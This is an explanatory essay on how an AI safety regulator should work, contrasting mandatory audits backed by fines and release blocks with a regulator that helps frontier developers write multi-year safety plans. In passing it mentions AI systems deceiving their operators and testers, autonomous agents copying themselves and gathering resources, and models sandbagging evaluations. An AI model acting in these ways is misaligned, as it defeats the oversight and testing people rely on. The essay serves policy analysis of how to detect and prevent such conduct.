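# How an AI safety regulator should work: regular audits with penalties, or help with multi-year safety planning

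## What an AI safety regulator does and where the two models differ

An AI safety regulator is a public body that oversees the companies building the most capable AI systems to prevent severe harm to the public. Governments have begun to write laws for these companies but have not settled how a regulator should spend its time. One approach is the audit model, in which an independent examiner checks each company against a standard at set intervals, and the regulator fines companies that fail or blocks their releases. Another is the planning model, in which each company must write and revise a safety plan covering several years, and the regulator provides forecasts, advice and shared research and helps rivals coordinate. The two models rest on different beliefs about why an AI company might fall short on safety.

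### The companies and the harms

The companies to be regulated are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that the United States has five to ten of them and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Before its 2023 summit on AI safety, the British government asked six companies for their safety policies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, according to Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*. A current list would also need Elon Musk's xAI, which Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, counts among the major laboratories. He expects perhaps a dozen firms to fall under the regulator he proposes,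 compared with more than 3,000 under the body that polices American stockbrokers. A regulator with so few firms can get to know each of them well, but each also has far more political influence than a typical brokerage.

Some harms from AI are already familiar, such as personalised phishing messages and sexual deepfakes, and existing criminal law covers many of them. The case for a special regulator rests mainly on harms that more capable systems could cause. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that give instructions for acquiring biological weapons, systems that deceive the people who operate and test them, and autonomous agents that copy themselves and gather resources until humans lose control. Ball and Ramakrishnan add large-scale cyber attacks. Thomas points out that if a harm is irreversible and no payment could make up for it, a lawsuit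 afterwards comes too late, so oversight has to work before the dangerous system reaches the public.

The size of these risks is disputed. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubted that the language models of 2023 gave a would-be attacker much more than a library could, and noted that a similar alarm over synthetic biology in 2010 came to little. AI systems have changed a great deal since 2023, so those doubts are weak evidence about current models. Their broader warning that a rule can have the wrong target has held up better. For instance, controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might do more against biological weapons than controls on language models.

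### Regulating a company or regulating a model

A law for frontier AI can attach its duties to a model or to the company that makes it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, attached them to the model. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. But the amount of computing used in training had become a poorer guide to what a model could do. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

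Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the company, and they explain why by comparing drugs with banks. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory does not usually make the drug riskier, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its procedures fail, which is why American law regulates many financial firms as firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider AI developers more like banks. Some of the serious risks do not depend on the properties of any single model. For example, a foreign government could steal an algorithm, an insider could sabotage the systems that protect the company, or managers could quietly abolish an internal check. Two models that are each fairly safe may also be dangerous together if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other has restricted knowledge about pathogens.

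Regulating the company also avoids the need to define a "new model". A law that requires a safety report for every new model needs such a definition, which is hard to write because developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models. A company-level law can instead require reports at regular intervals, plus one before any decision likely to bring a large jump in capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, that the law apply to companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company might try to split itself up to stay under the threshold, but courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic, and it would be easy to spot among so few firms. A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheaper models from companies well below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good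 answer for those models.

An auditor can examine either a single AI system before its release or a whole organisation. But a multi-year safety plan has to be written for a company, since few AI systems stay at the frontier that long.

### Five jobs and three kinds of rule

Regulators in any industry do some mixture of five jobs: they set standards, gather information, judge whether firms comply, advise, and sanction. According to Thomas, FINRA, the industry-run body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision, does four of these. It writes rules on matters from record-keeping to fraud, monitors its members' operations, examines members and investigates suspected violations, and can impose fines, suspensions or a permanent bar from the trade. Advising is just as ordinary, though it attracts less notice. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) mentions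 the non-binding guides that food regulators publish to show companies how to write a safety plan.

The jobs can be split between several bodies. Thomas proposes that an industry organisation write and enforce the rules for AI, with a new government agency making the final decisions. Guha and colleagues found no US agency with the position or the resources to audit AI systems, and they doubted that governments could easily ensure that outside auditors were independent.

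*Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) shows that deciding what form the rules take is separate from deciding how to enforce them. A rule can prescribe one of three things.

- **The method.** A regulator tells car makers to fit a particular type of catalytic converter. The example comes from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.
- **The result.** The regulator sets a limit on what leaves the exhaust pipe, and the car maker decides how to stay under it.
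- **The planning.** A meat-processing plant must work out where contamination could enter its own production line, choose its own controls and write down how it will check them. Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. An American court observed, in a case the Mercatus Center cites, that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark differs little from requiring headlights.

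Most regulation prescribes a method or a result. According to Coglianese and Lazer, prescribing a method works when an industry's firms are similar and its technology changes slowly, while prescribing a result works when the regulator can measure the harm at reasonable cost. When neither condition holds, they see a strong case for requiring firms to plan, provided that the regulator can get them to plan in earnest and carry out their plans. Frontier AI looks much like this last case, because its methods change within months and no instrument measures how near a company has come to a catastrophe.

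Rules also differ in how specific they are. Schuett and colleagues contrast a broad principle, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, with a detailed rule that names the test protocol a developer must follow. Detailed rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles last longer but take more work to enforce, because someone has to decide what they require in each case.

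An audit can be used with any of these rules. The auditor may check whether a company ran the prescribed test, kept its system within a limit, or did what it promised in its own plan. A check counts as an audit if someone independent of the company carries it out and concludes by stating whether the company meets a defined standard.

### What the regulator does not know

Every regulator knows less than the companies it oversees, a problem called information asymmetry. In frontier AI the gap is wide. Thomas notes that the details needed to judge risk, such as training data, training techniques and safety test results, are either trade secrets or employees' unwritten know-how. Government rules on pay and hiring also make it hard to recruit people who could interpret these details. Companies have little reason to close the gap themselves. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm lacks the motive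 to reveal what it knows about how its conduct causes harm. A badly designed law can make this worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous property brings new duties, a company does better not to look for it.

However, the companies also lack some of the information the regulator needs. Researchers disagree about which properties of an AI system would be alarming and how to measure them, so an inspector could read every company file without finding the answer. A regulator needs powers to demand documents and run its own tests to uncover what a company conceals, but it needs research, and probably the companies' cooperation in doing it, to learn what nobody yet knows.

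### The assumptions behind each model

The audit model assumes that companies could meet a sensible safety standard but may not want to, because a company that tests for longer releases later and loses customers to faster rivals. Thomas cites OpenAI, which shortened its safety testing before release, and Anthropic, which gave up a safety guarantee for new AI models, explaining that commitments by one company made little sense while its competitors were "blazing ahead". On this view, the regulator needs a clear standard, an examiner the company cannot turn away, and a penalty larger than the gain from violating the standard.

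The planning model is based on the assumption that companies are broadly willing to make their systems safe, but don't yet know how to do so for the systems they will have in two or three years, or would lose too much ground to rivals if they acted alone. Penalties do little good if nobody knows how to comply, so the regulator asks each company for a multi-year safety plan. The plan sets out, with dates, the risks the company expects, the safeguards it will need, the work to build them, and what it will do if that work runs late. The regulator's staff then spend most of their effort improving the plans.

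Anthropic's retreat fits both accounts. Thomas himself writes that competition left the company no choice, which means it was willing but could not act alone. A penalty on every developer might have kept it to its promise, and so might an agreement among rivals brokered by the regulator. A company's failure alone rarely shows whether it was unwilling or unable to do better.

| | Audit model | Planning model |
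|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Companies could meet a standard now | Companies do not yet know how, or cannot act alone |
| Information | Companies know the facts and may hide them; an examiner can find them | Much is unknown to everyone; companies and regulator must produce and share it |
| Incentives | Competition rewards cutting corners, so penalties must outweigh the gain | Companies are broadly willing, so help and coordination go a long way |
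| Time horizon | The latest system, or conduct since the last audit | Several years ahead |
| Regulator's main product | A judgement of pass or fail, with consequences | Better plans, backed by forecasts, advice and shared research |
| Typical failure | Box-ticking against an outdated standard | Plans that stay on paper, and a regulator too close to the companies |

The failures in the last row could happen with AI. *What Should Be Done*, an essay on American policy towards frontier models, warns that a government safety standard could become irrelevant within months of publication. As for planning, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to neglect costly plans unless the regulator finds a way to hold them to their promises. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, can happen under any design, but it is more likely when the regulator's daily work is helping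 companies.

The two models are analytical categories drawn from regulatory theory and from separate proposals for AI, and most real regulators mix them. Schuett and colleagues combine assumptions from both. They assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, as in the audit model, but also that safety practices are immature and developers are best placed to improve them, as in the planning model. The American workplace-safety regulator requires chemical plants to analyse their own hazards and write their own procedures, but also to certify those procedures every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years.

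Anderson-Samways and colleagues compared American federal agencies on several measures, including how often an agency's regulations refer to risk assessment and how heavily it has fined large listed companies. The Environmental Protection Agency ranked at the 99th percentile on the first and the 98th on the second. These measures are crude, and the researchers offer them only as a way to choose case studies. Still, the agency's scores suggest that one regulator can both build its rules around risk analysis and punish powerful companies.

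## The case for regular audits backed by penalties

Supporters of the audit model argue that competitive pressure makes long safety tests costly. Buyers cannot easily see which developer has tested its model thoroughly, so a careless developer can publish the same assurances as a careful one while spending much less. Economists call this adverse selection, and in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect it in frontier AI unless an independent party makes safety work visible. Voluntary audits would not be enough, because if only careful companies volunteer, they pay for audits while the riskiest companies go unexamined. Supporters therefore want to require audits of every competitor and penalize those that fail.

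Safety staff inside companies face the same pressure. They may have to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date, whereas an outside auditor does not answer to the people planning the launch. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. Those companies had volunteered for testing, though, so this is weak evidence of how an unwilling company would behave.

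Other industries often got strict oversight only after people had died. The United States began requiring approval of new drugs before sale after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Supporters of AI audits want strict oversight in place before a disaster happens. They also point to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Brundage and colleagues treat as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify its own work under commercial pressure.

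### How an audit works

Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each capability requires. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and to hold back any model above a stated threshold until extra safeguards work. An audit of that promise would work roughly like this.

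The auditor needs a standard, so the promise must be turned into things that can be checked. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest breaking the framework into a list of controls, such as a rule that a named executive reads the test results before release. The auditor then checks whether each control exists and works. Using the framework's own wording as the standard is cheaper, but doesn't clarify any vague phrases.

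The regulator must also decide which risks and which parts of the company an audit should cover. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the company. The company may run a riskier version internally, or change the settings of the public version a week after the audit. It may also guard its public product well but leave its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, poorly protected on its own servers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had approved.

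To check the biological-weapons promise, the auditor would need access to a version of the model with its safeguards removed, since the threshold concerns what the model could do if those safeguards failed. The auditor would also need test logs, the minutes of the release decision and interviews with staff to learn whether anyone follows the written procedure. This access creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a security review and later exploited it to reach data held by the bank Capital One. They suggest that companies vet reviewers, log every file the reviewers open and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

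In the testing stage, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and adds others that the company has never seen, because a company could train its model to do well on familiar questions. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the questions and the pass mark before any results come in. They also want auditors to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, and to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

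The auditor then writes an opinion stating what the audit covered, the conclusion, the reasons for it and how confident the auditor is. If the company withheld something without a good reason, the auditor should treat that as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do.

Before publication, the company sees a draft, corrects factual errors and receives recommendations for repairs. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to fix some faults at this stage, so a clean published opinion may go to a company that would have failed a month earlier. This is good for safety, but it makes published opinions a poor guide to how often companies fall short.

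The full report goes to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to the regulator. The public gets a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair.

Sanctions are the last step, and imposing them is the regulator's job. In the voluntary reviews that Homewood and colleagues discuss, the company decides what happens if it fails. Under their minimal option, failing a review delays nothing, so a company could release the model the same day. Under their more demanding options, the company holds off on certain actions until it complies in key areas. If a regulator could impose penalties, the company would no longer choose the consequences of failing.

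How often audits should be repeated depends on what the auditor is checking. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, but not models. Major models appear about every 110 days, according to figures in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), so three could come out between one annual audit and the next. Brundage and colleagues would combine annual or twice-yearly reviews of management with an extra review at each major release or serious incident, and with automatic monitoring of settings that change from day to day. Each audit opinion would list the conditions it rests on and lapse when one of them changed. Nobody has yet agreed how much a model should have to change before its certificate lapses.

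### Internal audit

Companies can do part of this checking themselves. An internal audit team examines how its employer manages risk and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers it examines. Listed companies and banks routinely have such teams. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any assurance work at frontier developers covered company-wide management or compliance with safety frameworks.

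An internal audit team in an AI company can work at three levels. Audits of models check whether the company's tests reveal what a model can do and whether its filters hold under attack. These audits are expensive, and their results go out of date quickly. Audits of systems test whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in daily use. Audits of governance check whether the right people make release decisions with the right information. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid the longest, but they can miss a technical failure. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and incident procedures before 2017, but it left known software flaws unrepaired and attackers used them.

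A company can staff an internal audit team with employees, hire an outside firm or mix the two. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists as needed, since the most sensitive material can then stay with employees. However, outsiders may suspect the company of judging itself too leniently, and Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. An internal team could still make outside audits cheaper by finding faults early and keeping records that an outsider can test.

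### How much an audit can establish

Two audits may both end in a clean opinion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor checked and how much they took on trust. The researchers describe their cost estimates as rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor examines | What a clean result can establish | What it can miss |
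|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, by sending it questions with safeguards on and off; some internal documents; key staff | The auditor's tests found no evidence of a particular danger | Practice that departs from the documents; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | One or more systems, with a partial view of their inner workings; logs, decision records and past incidents; staff from several departments | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
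| 3: high | Several years; up to several million dollars a year | Every model in full, all use of computing power, and major decisions as the company takes them | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus checks on the hardware, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | The company is keeping to the rules even if it has tried hard to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

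For the company that promised to test for biological weapons, a level 1 auditor would ask the model biological questions and read the company's account of its release decision. A level 2 auditor would also rerun a sample of the company's tests and read its records of the decision. A level 3 auditor would follow the decision as the company made it. Level 4 is meant to expose a company that hid a second model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues based this level partly on arms control, and they imagine the United States and China using it to check on each other.

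They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors can already work at this level. In one early example, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. A level 1 audit also reveals more than a company's own account does, and it costs little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on a frontier system.

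The researchers set level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might include, for example, any company that had produced a system less than three months behind the best within the past year. The newest capabilities are the least well understood, and a level 1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says about them. In January 2026 the researchers thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in common methods and in ways of protecting trade secrets. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but were unsure of both dates.

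The argument for penalties rests on the premise that a company has a motive to cheat, but a level 2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Audits at this level can catch negligence, skipped procedures and reports that quote only the favourable test results. These may be the most common failures, and penalties for them give managers a reason to take care. A company determined to hide a dangerous system could still pass. Until the higher levels become practical, a regulator would have to rely on whistleblowers and heavy penalties for false statements to deal with such a company.

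### A blueprint built on government examiners

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the most complete American plan for mandatory audits. It would apply to any company that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would publish a safety framework that meets minimum standards set by a federal regulator and covers five dangers: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyber attacks, the automation of AI research, harmful manipulation, and systems that escape human control. The regulator would revise the standards periodically and could change the technical requirements, but could not reduce the public's margin of safety.

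Examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework, which the blueprint calls compliance, and whether the framework is good enough, which it calls adequacy. Private firms might eventually help check compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy itself.

Americans for Responsible Innovation sees no healthy market of private verifiers today, so it proposes that government examiners do all the work at first. Once the regulator had certified that there were enough accredited verifiers for a given danger, each company would undergo two examinations for that danger, one by the government and one by a verifier the company chose. In a final phase, the company would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. A large gap between the two findings would prompt a review. The companies' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and the government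 would do some of the examinations in every phase so that its staff kept the skill.

The blueprint would also let senior officials immediately halt the development or use of a model in emergencies that the standards did not foresee. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The blueprint does not specify amounts for its ordinary penalties, a large gap in a plan that depends on deterrence.

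Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* illustrates the plan with an invented company, Unicorn AI. Unicorn files its framework within 60 days of coming under the law, and the regulator reviews and publishes it. A standing team of 10 to 12 federal examiners then starts working inside the company, as bank supervisors do at the largest American banks. This goes further than a periodic audit, because the examiners are there every day and can notice, for example, that a test that used to take six weeks now takes two.

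In the story, Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it plans to use a new model internally. A separate team of specialists has 30 days to test the model without its safeguards, using tests Unicorn has never seen. If they find nothing, Unicorn may go ahead. The testers get further with cyber attacks than Unicorn's own staff did, far enough to cross a threshold in Unicorn's framework. Unicorn thinks its existing safeguards are sufficient, but the testers disagree. The lead examiner sends a letter of findings, and Unicorn has seven days to reply with a plan for better tests and stronger safeguards. Unicorn stops using the model internally in the meantime because its own framework requires it to. The matter takes a few weeks and never becomes public.

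Unicorn, the invented company, gives way quickly. A real company with a billion dollars at stake might dispute the test results or go to court over whether its model had crossed the threshold. But the story explains why its writers expect the emergency power to be used so rarely. The delay to Unicorn's model is enough to make the company do the work, without a fine.

### Anthropic's call for mandatory testing

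Two months earlier, Anthropic, one of the companies that such a law would cover, had asked for something similar. It had supported state laws that require developers to describe their safety practices, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough. The paper cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company says found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Quartz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, which are useful products subject to binding safety rules.

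Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) proposes rules for developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Every six months, they would publish a report on the risks from all their models.

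Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, work with the company's most capable models and question the company, then publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company's assessment of each danger. The company could generally not restrict what the evaluator published, including criticism of the company's conduct during the review, except to protect confidential material.

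Anthropic is less definite about the power to block a release and offers governments several options. In the main one, an agency could act if a required report or evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access, or if the company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Fines for failing to test, publish or report would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, though the framework gives no percentage.

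The framework also lists ways governments could restrain the agency. They could require it to go to court for every remedy, or forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. Under the second restraint, the decision to block a dangerous model would depend largely on what the company or its evaluator had written. A timid evaluator could then prevent the regulator from acting, so Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

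Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, since rules that bind every large developer would also bind its rivals. This does not undermine the argument, which is that a careful company needs its rivals to bear the same costs, but it does mean that the details deserve outside scrutiny. Leading developers also disagree on those details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI had published a proposal eight days earlier in which the evaluator has no power to stop a release.

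### When a penalty deters

A fine deters a company that expects to lose more by breaking the rule than it gains. In the simplest form of this condition, the company complies when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator detects the violation and makes the penalty stick, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what the company gains by cutting corners.

If the maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, a hypothetical developer with a turnover of $50 billion can be fined at most $1.5 billion. If skipping some safety work would let it release a model early and earn an extra $1 billion, the fine deters it only when the chance of detection is greater than 1 ÷ 1.5, or two thirds. If the chance is one half, the expected fine is $750 million, and the company gains $250 million on average by breaking the rule.

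A two-thirds chance is hard to achieve, because the regulator has to find the violation and then defend the fine in court. If it has an 80% chance of succeeding at each stage, the combined chance is 64%, which is slightly too low. The calculation also assumes the maximum fine. If the company expects to pay half of that, even certain detection will not deter it, because $750 million is less than the $1 billion it stands to gain. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion, or 10% of turnover.

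Daily fines can look larger than they are. A draft bill in the US Congress would require audits twice a year and allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). One violation lasting 100 days would cost at most $100 million, a tenth of the gain in the example. The regulator would need to prove ten such violations to take away the whole gain.

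The formula leaves out some of a company's potential losses. Customers may leave after a bad audit, and victims may sue, so a fine somewhat below what the formula requires can still deter violations. The formula also assumes that a company weighs the penalty against the gain from breaking the rules. If a company skipped a test because nobody was responsible for it, the audit may help it more than the fine does.

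Power to block the release changes the sum, because a company that fails the audit loses the early release as well as paying the fine. It now keeps the gain only if the audit misses the problem, which happens with a chance of 1 − p. The company complies when

p × F > (1 − p) × G

With the same figures, the required chance of detection falls from two thirds to 40%. If fixing the model after a failed audit also delays the release, at a cost of another $500 million, the required chance falls to one third. But blocking a release does little by itself. Without a fine or extra delay, a company caught cutting corners would be no worse off than one that had done the work properly from the start, so the risk of being caught wouldn't deter it.

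Blocking sales until an audit is complete also makes violations easier to detect. With fines alone, the regulator has to uncover a hidden failure in a model already on sale. With blocking, a company that refuses the audit cannot release its model, and everyone can see a public release that lacks one. This advantage disappears when a company uses a model only internally, which is one reason the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation also requires the examination before internal use.

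The strongest reason for blocking a model is that a fine, like a lawsuit, comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so a fine may not cover the damage. However, a regulator with the power to block will sometimes delay a safe model, which hurts its customers as well as its maker. The 30-day limit on testing in the Unicorn story and the role for the courts in Anthropic's proposal are both meant to reduce the harm from such delays.

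### Auditing without a settled standard

Critics of the audit model object that frontier AI has no settled standard to audit against. Brundage and colleagues concede that no generally accepted criteria exist in enough detail, and that current laws mostly require companies to have some kind of safety policy without specifying much of its content. A penalty for failing an arbitrary test would punish companies without making anyone safer.

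Supporters of audits usually reply that auditors can begin with what companies have already promised. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025, and Homewood and colleagues report that two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, or released a model that its own rules required it to hold back, without settling the science of AI risk. Such reviews are also likely to improve behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers.

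This reply addresses whether companies comply with their frameworks, but not whether those frameworks are adequate. A company can fully comply with a weak framework and receive a clean opinion. It can also rewrite the framework when a promise becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it gave up a guarantee that its rivals had not matched. Homewood and colleagues point out that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released. Two companies with such rules could each relax their safeguards in response to the other, and an auditor would find both in compliance.

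If a regulator fines companies for breaking their own promises, the company that promised the most runs the greatest risk of a fine, and its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Audits of voluntary commitments therefore need a minimum standard that companies cannot negotiate away.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the regulator build up minimum standards over time, drawing on the companies' published frameworks, independent research and the findings of earlier examinations. In the Unicorn story, the dispute over cyber testing ends with the regulator setting a minimum standard for every developer's testing method, which Unicorn already meets by then. In this way, a safeguard that one company has shown to work can become a requirement for all of them.

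The method works best where at least one company has found a good safeguard. The blueprint does not limit the regulator to existing practice, but if nobody yet knows how to control a danger, the regulator has no proven method to copy. If there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment would stop under the blueprint until the dispute is settled. This would protect the public in the meantime, but the company would still have to work out what to build.

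## The case for a regulator that helps companies plan years ahead

An auditor can only check a safeguard that already exists. Supporters of the planning model think the harder job comes earlier, when a company has to foresee that it will need a safeguard, work out how to build it and finish it before the danger arrives.

Some safeguards may take longer to build than the danger takes to appear. Anthropic (2026) publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals, which included a project to test extreme security measures such as isolated computer networks. By May 2026 the company doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It also thinks AI systems could plausibly do the work of large teams of top researchers as early as the start of 2027. If Anthropic is right on both counts, a company that waits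 for an auditor to find its network too weak before building a stronger one could be running a dangerous model long before the new network is ready.

Audits of current systems give little warning of such a gap. An auditor could find every safeguard in good order at a company where nobody is working on the next set. The company would keep passing audits until its safeguards were inadequate for a new model, and would then fail with no quick way to recover.

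Other preparations are beyond any single company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, lists the safeguards the company plans for each dangerous capability and a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to meet the stricter set alone, because its rivals might not follow.

Some safeguards are also easier to put in place when every company takes part. Under Anthropic's policy, the level of security needed depends on the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, so developers inside the regime would not have to defend their models against each other. No company can create such a regime alone, but a regulator that had seen every company's plans could ask all of them to have a safeguard ready by the same date.

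### Management-based regulation

The idea of regulating how companies plan is older than modern AI. Under management-based regulation, as Coglianese and Lazer describe it, the government lists the topics a plan must cover, such as hazards, ways to reduce them, monitoring and staff training, and each firm writes its own plan.

American meat plants have worked this way since the Department of Agriculture issued new rules in 1996. A plant sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, at each point where it can remove or reduce a hazard. It must also write down what it will do if a reading falls outside the limit, including how it will find the cause and keep the affected food off the market. A trigger in an AI safety plan would work like these limits, and the company would choose its response before it had a valuable product waiting for release.

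Coglianese and Lazer see several advantages in letting a firm decide what goes in its plan. The firm knows its own processes and can often find a cheaper remedy than a regulator could. Managers are more likely to think a rule reasonable if they wrote it. They also rarely look for improvements unless they expect the search to pay for itself, so a duty to plan forces them to look for improvements they would otherwise miss.

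The approach suits industries that vary between firms or over time, and in frontier AI the changes over time matter more. The handful of developers train broadly similar models, but a safeguard that works on this year's models may fail on next year's. The similarity between developers helps a planning regulator in one respect, because a safeguard that one developer invents has a good chance of working for the others. Shared research should therefore help a larger share of companies than it would among thousands of different factories.

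### When help is enough

Coglianese and Lazer also model a firm's decision to plan. The firm first compares the cost of planning, C, with the gain it expects from carrying out whatever plan results, E(M). If it refuses to plan, it expects to pay a penalty, P. It therefore plans when

E(M) − C > −P

In one example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million and a 90% chance that it will reveal nothing useful, so the expected gain is $100,000. If planning costs $150,000 and there is no penalty, the firm does not plan.

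A regulator could threaten a penalty of more than $50,000, or it could make planning cheaper. If free training and technical advice brought the cost down to $50,000, the firm would plan without any threat. This is the best economic argument for a regulator that helps companies plan, and Coglianese and Lazer mention training and expertise as an alternative to punishment in this situation.

Firms have less reason to plan if planning can uncover safety measures they will be forced to pay for. Coglianese and Lazer add a 10% chance that the firm will discover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force it to spend $2 million on it. Carrying out the plan then has an expected loss of $100,000 instead of an expected gain of $100,000. Even with the cheaper planning, the firm now expects to lose $150,000 overall, so it will plan only if it expects a larger penalty for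 refusing. A regulator that enforces plans but does not require them may therefore end up with less planning than one that does nothing, and it also gives firms a reason to hide what their planning revealed.

What the regulator has to enforce therefore depends on the firm's own interests, as the table shows.

| The firm's interests | What the regulator must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning pays, and so does acting on the plan | Nothing; voluntary guidelines may be enough | The European Commission's voluntary scheme for environmental management |
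| Planning looks too expensive, but the measures it reveals would pay for themselves | Planning | The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals |
| Planning looks worthwhile, but the measures cost more than they earn | Carrying out the plan, and enough openness to show what the firm found | A firm that looks for savings from cutting pollution and finds only expensive remedies |
| Neither planning nor acting pays | Both | American meat safety rules |

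Coglianese and Lazer think the last situation is probably the most common. A frontier developer may be in a different situation for each safeguard. It has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its models, but it would suffer only part of the harm from a biological attack that its model made easier. Advice alone might improve its defences against theft, but its protections against biological weapons would probably need enforcement too.

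### Applying the idea to AI

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), argue that management-based regulation suits AI because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which work only if somebody knows in advance where the road will go, and management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore but requires a person to keep hold of it.

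Under Coglianese and Crum's approach, a company would document what its AI system is for, identify how it could fail and whom it could harm, and write procedures for its engineers to follow. It would keep revising these through a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. The law could give regulators access to the documents and training information, and could provide for outside auditors to review the plans. More dangerous systems would need stricter oversight, which might mean more frequent monitoring, more disclosure, or the regulator's approval of the plan and periodic reviews of how it was working. Coglianese and Crum would also allow fixed rules where the remedy is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves.

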